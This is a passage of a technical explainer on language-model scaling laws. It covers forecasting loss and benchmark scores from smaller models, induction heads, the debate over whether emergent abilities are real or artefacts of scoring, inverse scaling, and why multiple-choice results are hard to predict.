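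Loss would not stop falling as soon as developers ran out of new text. With 400 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.74, which would eliminate more than four-fifths of the reducible loss that Chinchilla had left. After that, a larger model could lower the loss only to 1.72, unless developers repeated text, generated more or found it outside the public web. This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it extends the formula across an 85,000-fold increase in compute and assumes that the last of the web's text is as useful as the first. Still, it suggests that cost will limit many developers before they run out of text.

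### The record of successful predictions

People who trust the curve can cite a long record. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 then stayed on the curve. Later corrections changed the advice about how to allocate compute and the estimates of how much it reduces loss, but none showed that larger, well-trained models had stopped improving.

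The best single case is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted the formula

L = a × C^b + c

in which b is negative and c is the floor, and made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run. (The report also predicted performance on some coding problems, which is a separate matter.) With the Chinchilla exponents, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute removes about three-quarters of the reducible loss, so this was not a forecast of a trivial change. It also shows that a developer doesn't need to know the true floor. A fitted one can be good enough across four orders of magnitude.

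The evidence for this prediction is OpenAI's own account of one run, and a laboratory has little reason to publicise forecasts that failed. The company also trained the small models with the same methods as the large one and measured every model's loss on the same text, a collection of its own code. An outsider who compares models from different companies has neither advantage.

This is strong evidence that a developer that first trains a careful series of smaller models can forecast the loss of its next run or two. Forecasting equally far ahead from today's largest runs would be much harder. Ten thousand times their 10²⁶ FLOP is 10³⁰ FLOP, about 20 times the compute at which a run with 20 tokens per parameter would use up the public text. Small runs with plenty of fresh text can't show how a model will perform without it.

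## How average loss hides particular skills

A developer that correctly forecasts its next model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most skills matter for very few of those tokens.

Suppose the ability to add matters for one token in 100,000. A model that can't add has a loss of 3 on those tokens, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of 5%. A model that can add has a loss of 0.1 on them, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. If the two models predict everything else equally well, their average losses differ by 2.9 divided by 100,000, or about 0.00003. According to the Chinchilla formula, making Chinchilla's training run less than 0.1% larger would lower its average loss by the same amount.

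Loss forecasts are far too coarse to detect such a difference. A good forecast for a large run has an error of 2.5%, so more than 1,600 skills of this size could be present or absent without moving the loss outside that range.

The average can also fall by 0.00003 without the model learning to add, as in this invented example.

| | Loss on sums | Loss on everything else | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
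| Original model | 3.00 | 2.00000 | 2.00001 |
| Model that learns to add | 0.10 | 2.00000 | 1.99998 |
| Model that predicts other text slightly better | 3.00 | 1.99997 | 1.99998 |

In real models, a minority of tokens accounts for most of the average loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a series of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they added almost nothing to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. A skill the model has already mastered therefore adds little to its average loss, however often the model uses it.

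### Many sudden gains in one smooth curve

If skills arrive suddenly, we might expect a loss curve full of small steps. Michaud and colleagues proposed a model in which the steps average out. It has three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given one or it hasn't.
2. Models learn the most useful ones first.
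3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law. The k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1 + α).

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has the loss

L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that need a skill the model lacks)

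The combined frequency of all the skills after the n-th is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so the reducible loss is a power law in the number of skills learned. The model still learns each skill all at once, but each skill affects so few tokens that the loss curve looks smooth.

To derive a scaling law for parameter count, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same amount of the network's capacity, so a model twice as large can hold twice as many skills. Across the first six Pythia models, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, or about 5.6% for each doubling of the parameters. If that exponent reflects the distribution of skills, a model has to learn twice as many skills for each further 5.6% reduction in loss.

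For training text, the argument is much like Hutter's theory of learning separate facts and gives the same exponent, α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. This prediction fits the Chinchilla results poorly. The published exponent for parameters is 0.34, which implies 0.25 for text, but the published value for text is 0.28. With the corrected constants, the prediction for text is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, which is larger than the exponent for parameters.

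*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise found that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. It proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next. This model gives equal exponents for parameters and steps, which is closer to published results, but in some cases it predicts that extra parameters bring no improvement, which is plainly wrong. The general idea of many small jumps may still be correct even if both models get the details wrong.

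To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to fit it, consisting of 500 small tasks. In each task, a network receives a 100-digit string of ones and zeros, plus extra inputs that identify the task, and has to determine whether three particular positions in the string contain an odd number of ones. The positions differ from task to task. The most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. As the team enlarged the networks and the training set, the average loss fell along a power law, but on any one task the network went from failure to success fairly abruptly. It learned the common tasks first.

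The pattern is less clear in language models. On some tokens in the Pythia experiment, loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, much as several genes can affect height. This explanation is hard to test, because many small steps can approximate almost any smooth curve. The team also had only one model of each size, and they acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

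They also looked for the skills themselves by sorting 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens whose predictions would respond similarly to changes in each of the model's parameters. One group contained numbers that continued a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the two agree, but only loosely. The method also assumes that each token depends on one skill, which the team calls "likely unrealistic".

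Later work supports the more modest claim that averages hide sudden changes, even if not every skill is all-or-nothing. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

### Induction heads

One sudden change is large enough to see in the average loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic traced it to induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A transformer's attention layers contain many heads, each of which collects information from earlier tokens in its own way. An induction head completes patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more probable.

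Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier one marks each token with information about the token before it. When A comes up again, the later one finds the token marked "came after A", which is B, and copies it. For example, a model that has already processed "Dursley" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book can use this to complete the name when "Durs" reappears. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that have never occurred together before.

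Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to roughly 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve has a small bump at that point, the only place where it gets steeper.

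Several experiments suggest that the heads caused the improvement. Models with a single layer can't form ordinary induction heads, and they showed no jump. When the team altered the design so that one layer could perform the same function, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training than usual. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text. The evidence is weaker for large models. The heads and the improvement arrived together, but the team had as few as 15 snapshots of each training run and did not remove the heads.

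*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the same sequence in a much simpler setting. A small network had to label an item using two labelled examples. It first learned only to pick at random between the two labels in those examples, ignoring three others from training. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.69. Then an induction circuit formed, the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

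A useful skill can make some predictions worse. After "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice, the Anthropic models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". The average loss combines these worse predictions with the improved ones.

The bump is visible because repetition is so common in text. Olsson and colleagues point out that the change when a model learns arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve". A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

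### Equal loss, unequal skill

A model can predict text well in more than one way. For example, a model might have to fill in a hidden bracket in strings that always contain equal numbers of left and right brackets. It could count the brackets and supply whichever kind is missing, or it could learn a large collection of arbitrary patterns that happen to give the right answer for every valid string. Both methods reach a loss of zero, but only a model that counts brackets has learned something useful for strings that don't balance.

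In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues at Stanford used this example in a proof and looked for the same effect in experiments. They generated text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They then trained models with up to 730 million parameters to fill in hidden tokens, until many had almost reached that minimum. To measure what else a model had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations.

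One dataset came from a randomly generated grammar. The tests on it asked for a grammatical category at a given position in a sentence.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose representations are the correct probabilities for every token, with no sign of the grammar that produced them. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy.

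Less artificial differences in training also affected test scores. Models kept improving on the tests when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models outperformed smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data and 2.0 points on more realistic text written by a language model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in ordinary training, which pushes a model towards parameter settings where small changes barely affect the loss. In their experiments, models with such settings did better on the tests. Larger models have more possible settings for training to find.

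The experiments show that equal loss does not guarantee equal skill, but they provide much less evidence about the size of the effect in practice, because models trained on real text are far from the lowest possible loss and nobody trains a commercial model to be bad at other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are a more practical example. Their pretraining losses are nearly equal and their scores are very different, although post-training caused the difference.

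Loss predicts skills much better when developers keep the training recipe fixed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more text. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, meaning that models with lower loss almost always scored higher.

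This result is compatible with the Stanford one, because Du and colleagues held the text, the tokenizer and the design constant. A developer can usually trust the loss to rank models from the same series, but not models with different training data or methods.

### What counts as an emergent ability

Even with a reliable ranking, a developer can't tell when a skill will appear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against training compute, the line stays near random guessing and then climbs well above it. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

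They collected dozens of examples. The table gives the smallest model in which researchers had seen each ability.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written steps when adding 8-digit numbers, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
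| Answering questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The skill in the last row appeared after people had begun to doubt that scale would produce it. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example of the task. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then scored well above chance. It reads in one direction, like GPT-3, but used about eight times as much compute.

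The same skill can appear at different scales in different models. GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. A version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better than chance on all 14, with less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and design may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team later got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

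A skill can appear suddenly during training without being absent from smaller models. Induction heads, for example, appear suddenly but form at about the same point in training in small and large models, as long as the model has at least two layers, so they don't fit the definition.

### Whether the jump comes from the score

An ability may also look absent from smaller models only because of the way researchers score it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explains many of the published examples. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

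accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model's per-token accuracy improves a great deal, but it gets hardly any more complete answers right. Between the second row and the last, per-token accuracy improves less, yet the model goes from getting most complete answers wrong to getting most of them right. Researchers looking at the same outputs would therefore see a sudden new ability if they counted complete answers, but steady progress if they counted wrong tokens.

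Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump as model size increased. When the team instead scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth.

They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100.

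A large gap between model sizes can also exaggerate a jump. The two largest models in the experiment had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. A skill could develop gradually over that range and still look sudden to someone who tests only those two models.

For other models, the team relied on published results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first in a multiple-choice question. This percentage partly reflects how often BIG-Bench uses those scores. In a more direct test that avoided this problem, the team took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored them by the probability LaMDA gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

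The researchers also created jumps on purpose by changing how they scored small image-recognition networks. The networks improved smoothly when the researchers scored one image at a time, but a new ability seemed to emerge when a network had to classify every image in a set correctly to get any credit.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get right.

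On a multiple-choice question, a small change in probability can move a model's score from 0 to 1 if it lifts the right option from just below a wrong one to just above it. Over hundreds of questions, these changes should happen at different scales, so accuracy should rise gradually. If accuracy jumps on the whole test, something must have made many questions change at about the same scale.

The paper makes a strong case that some reported jumps came from how the models were scored. It explicitly does not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the idea still held. Two problems remain even in the cases that Schaeffer and colleagues explained best.

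The real test of a smooth measure is whether it can predict a larger model's skills before anyone trains that model. Finding such a measure afterward is not a forecast. Predicting how often a model will get complete answers right requires a very accurate estimate of its chance of getting each token right, because small errors compound over the length of the answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 99% accuracy per token gives 37% of complete answers correct, and 98% gives only 13%.

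Users often need the whole answer to be right. If a model adds two numbers and writes 9,912 instead of 1,912, only one digit is wrong, but the sum is useless. The same is true of a program that doesn't run because of one wrong character. For these users, a sudden jump in fully correct answers is a real change in what the model can do, even if its underlying abilities changed gradually.

Some tasks require several skills at once, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of applying each skill correctly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes earlier work in which a capability that combines several smoothly improving skills appears abruptly. If a task needs five independent skills and a model has a 60% chance of applying each correctly, it succeeds 8% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds 59% of the time. Giving partial credit would raise the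 first model's score, but it would still fail the whole task 92% of the time.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues looked for jumps in test scores that would remain under smoother scoring. They saved copies of three models (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters) about every 43 billion tokens of training and plotted each copy's test scores against its loss.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of mathematical word problems in English, and the same set in Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. All three models began to improve at the same loss despite their very different sizes, so the threshold seems to depend on how well a model predicts text rather than on its number of parameters.

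For the two exams, the team also measured the average probability that the models gave to the correct option. This score has no cut-off, but it also stayed flat while loss was above 2.2 and rose once loss fell below that level. This is the best evidence here against the view that jumps come only from how answers are scored.

A third measure, the Brier score, gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The score fell faster below the threshold but was already falling above it.

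This earlier fall need not mean that the models were learning the answers. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%. It is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score is 1.5. If it learns only to be less confident and gives each option 25%, its Brier score falls to 0.75, though it is still no better than chance at identifying the right answer. A smooth improvement in a continuous score can therefore wrongly suggest that a skill is approaching.

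It is unclear why four different tests share a threshold. Having to learn how multiple-choice questions work doesn't seem to explain it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with nearly the same format, improved from the start, and the word problems are not multiple-choice. Du and colleagues think difficulty matters more, since RACE supplies the article that contains the answer while the exams require outside knowledge.

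They proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. OpenAI has also tied abilities to levels of its own models' loss. A developer that already knew the threshold could use it, because loss is fairly predictable. But the scores of models with loss above 2.2 didn't show where the improvement would begin. The 2.2 figure also applies only to this team's text and tokenizer, so another developer would have to find its own.

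### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Like loss, a test score is an average, so it can stay flat while performance on particular questions changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, took tasks with apparent jumps and grouped the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions first got worse and later recovered, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two patterns offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began its steady improvement.

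These invented scores show how that can happen on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| 100 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The columns before the last show that the models were changing all along. In the last column alone, three models appear to have learned nothing before a sudden breakthrough. A model can score below the 25% expected from guessing if it has learned just enough to prefer a plausible wrong answer.

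If Wu and Lo are right, some jumps are unexpected mainly because researchers report one number for the whole test. Their method for predicting a jump, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses the separate trends for easy and hard questions. This explanation differs from Schaeffer and colleagues', but both could be true. The final rise is still real, since the larger models in the example answer many more questions correctly.

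### Models that learn the skill by luck

Developers rarely train more than one large model of each size, so it is also hard to separate the effect of scale from luck in any of the evidence from large models. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training text. Models that differ only in their seeds usually reach similar losses but may learn different skills.

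*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested this by training many small models from scratch on addition, with different seeds at each of several sizes. The models then had to add longer numbers than those they had trained on. At many sizes, they split into two clusters, one that did well and one that did poorly. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

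Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill. Averaged over many seeds, the success rate rises in a straight line. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch, where the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed. Another laboratory using the same procedure could see the switch at a different size.

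On this account, scale gradually changes the odds that a model learns a skill, though each model either learns it or doesn't. This partly supports both sides of the dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, including the split between models trained with different random seeds.

Small models trained only on addition are very different from a frontier model trained on trillions of tokens. A large model's training data may contain so many examples of most skills that the random seed makes little difference. This is hard to check, because training a frontier model with ten seeds would cost ten times as much as training it once. For any skill that does depend on the seed, even a perfect forecast would give only the probability that the next model will have it.

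## How well skills have been predicted from smaller models

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers have used smaller models trained in the same way to forecast larger models' results on groups of coding problems, averages over many tests, and single tests. The forecasts for groups and averages have been much more accurate than those for single tests.

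### GPT-4's coding scores

When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, it also forecast how well the model would do on part of HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method. Smaller models, none with more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, attempted each problem many times, and the share of attempts that worked gave the pass rate. OpenAI then fitted the formula

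average of −ln(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, a and k are positive constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. Minus the logarithm of the pass rate works like loss, so lower is better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute halves this average.

| Compute, relative to the large model | Average of −ln(pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
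|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1/10 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 75% |

The last column is a geometric mean, as is the typical probability of a token. The smallest model fails nine times out of ten, but a simple curve through the smaller models' results extends to the result of a larger model that usually succeeds.

OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI did not quantify these errors.

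The method works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore leaves out the problems that small models never solve, which developers would most like to know about. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models score lower than smaller ones on some tasks. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and a competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected examples. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone took a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and won. The expected result was a loss of $88, so the right answer is no, despite the win.

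The difficulty comes from the worked examples that the model sees before the question. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the examples all have correct answers, but the good bets in them always win and the bad bets always lose. The wrong rule, that a bet was good if it paid off, therefore fits every example. In tasks like this, a wrong answer can be the more probable continuation of the text, and larger models may choose it more consistently because they are more confident.

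Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the line from earlier models would have predicted a further fall, and could not have worked out from the falling scores when the recovery would begin. Researchers call this fall and recovery U-shaped scaling, and Wu and Lo found the same pattern among the hard questions in tests with apparent jumps. One plausible explanation is that a mid-sized model is good enough to notice the misleading pattern but not to work out the odds.

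### Averages over many tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast the average result on 17 tests. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public collections of text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their method has two steps. A scaling law first gives the loss from the training compute and the number of tokens per parameter. A second formula then converts the loss, L, into the average share of questions that the model gets wrong:

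error = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

Here ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the small models. With invented values of 0.8, 2 and 0.7, a fall in loss from 3 to 2.5 reduces the error from 56% to 45%, and a further fall to 2 reduces it to 31%. Equal reductions in loss therefore improve the average score by increasing amounts. Pachocki expects something similar near the loss floor, though these experiments covered only fairly small models.

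The team fitted the first formula to five small models, and the second to the same five plus a larger one with 1.4 billion parameters. They then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 21 times as much compute as all six together. The table gives the relative error of each forecast. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast was 54% or 6%.

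| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tests | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

Averaging helps because irregularities in one test partly cancel those in another. But an error of 0.05% must be partly luck, since the same method missed by almost 3% on different training text. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The five remaining models had used about 240 times less compute than the target. The team could still predict the target's loss to within 0.7% from those five, so predicting scores took larger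 experiments than predicting loss.

The choice of tests also made prediction easier. The team chose the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. The average therefore covers skills that very small models already had to some degree.

### One test at a time

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tests and sorted them into six groups by how scores changed as loss fell.

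| Behaviour | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It improves over part of the range and gets worse over another |
| Noisy | It improves, but the results scatter widely |
| Trendless | It has no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then climbs steeply along an S-shaped curve |

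Only 18 tests, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 fell into the remaining five groups.

That figure applies to small models and one simple formula, so forecasters may be able to do better. Scores on a breakthrough test do follow a curve, but the curve is hard to extend from its flat part. Other tests may show no trend only because the models are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second group of models with a narrow range of losses, but did show one over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' models. Still, the tests came from well-known collections, and a developer who picks one at random can't assume that its scores will follow a simple law.

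Small differences in procedure also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean scaling law in the second group of models. The two groups of models differed in design, and their tests used different question wording and numbers of answer choices.

The text used to measure loss can even change which of two training datasets looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared RedPajama and C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on web text from C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages.

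| Model | CoQA score | Loss on web text | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on C4 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Trained on RedPajama | 30% | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The two models do equally well on the test. On a graph of score against web-text loss, the RedPajama model reaches 30% at a higher loss, so its training text seems to give more skill for the same loss. On a graph of score against code loss, the C4 model reaches 30% at a much higher loss, so C4 seems to be the better training text. C4 consists of filtered English, so a model trained on it may predict code badly without being any worse at conversation. A developer who compares training collections this way is partly measuring how closely each one resembles the text used to measure loss.

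### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of these tests are multiple-choice. A model passes a question if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a major reason that forecasts fail.

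Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.32. A scaling law correctly forecasts that a larger model will give the right option 0.35. Two larger models could both fit that forecast but choose different options, because the forecast doesn't specify the probability of the wrong option.

| Model | Right option | Closest rival | Other two options | Answers correctly? | Brier score |
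|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 and 0.18 | No | 0.66 |
| Larger model, stronger rival | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.13 and 0.12 | No | 0.61 |
| Larger model, weaker rival | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.19 and 0.18 | Yes | 0.57 |

In the second row, the right option's probability has risen, but the rival's has risen more, and the model still gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability can't distinguish this model from the one in the row below. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit, doesn't solve the problem, because the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.

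Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on a dozen well-known benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. When the result was the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. That share dropped to about 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options, as a multiple-choice test in effect does. Converting the result into right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Each of these conversions generally made results on the other benchmarks harder to predict from compute too.

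If a model gives the right option more than half of the probability, no wrong option can beat it. Below one half, a wrong option can win, depending on how the remaining probability is split. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out over a whole test, because the same shift can change the result on one question and not on another. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. This might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together, but nobody had shown that such forecasts extend reliably to larger models. These shifts explain why a score is hard to calculate from the right answer's probability alone. A particular test may still have a stable relation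 between the two, which some of the better methods try to find.

### Methods that do better on single tests

One improvement is to replace the average loss over general text with the loss on the test's own right answers. Meta did this when it forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, extended the approach to eight tests. For each one, the Chinchilla formula with new constants gives the task loss, and a second formula converts that into accuracy:

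accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(−k × (task loss − L₀)))

The second formula is an S-shaped curve that starts near the level of guessing, rises as the task loss falls, and then flattens out. The constants in both formulas come from small models.

The team trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the test scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger ones combined. On four of the eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both larger models. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

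The middle step was essential to this result. When Bhagia and colleagues instead predicted accuracy directly from the numbers of parameters and tokens, the average error was more than 30 points. Direct laws can still work in other cases. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval went straight from compute to results, and Krajewski and colleagues have also developed direct laws. The choice of formula and score probably matters more than the number of steps.

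Bhagia and colleagues also tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong options into account, which the multiple-choice mechanism suggests should help. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it improved the forecast on four tests and worsened it on the other four. On MMLU, the relative error rose from 0.7% to 20.2%.

The method succeeded partly because the team chose and formatted its tests carefully. The team excluded two tests because their results were too noisy. It also had models rank the full text of each answer instead of choosing a letter, because models can't reliably answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. To forecast scores in the letter format, the team would have had to predict that ability too.

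A developer can identify some doubtful forecasts before training a large model by checking how noisy a small model's results are. On some tests, the small model's task loss still moved up and down between saved copies near the end of training. These were generally the tests with the largest forecasting errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82.

#### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a later skill

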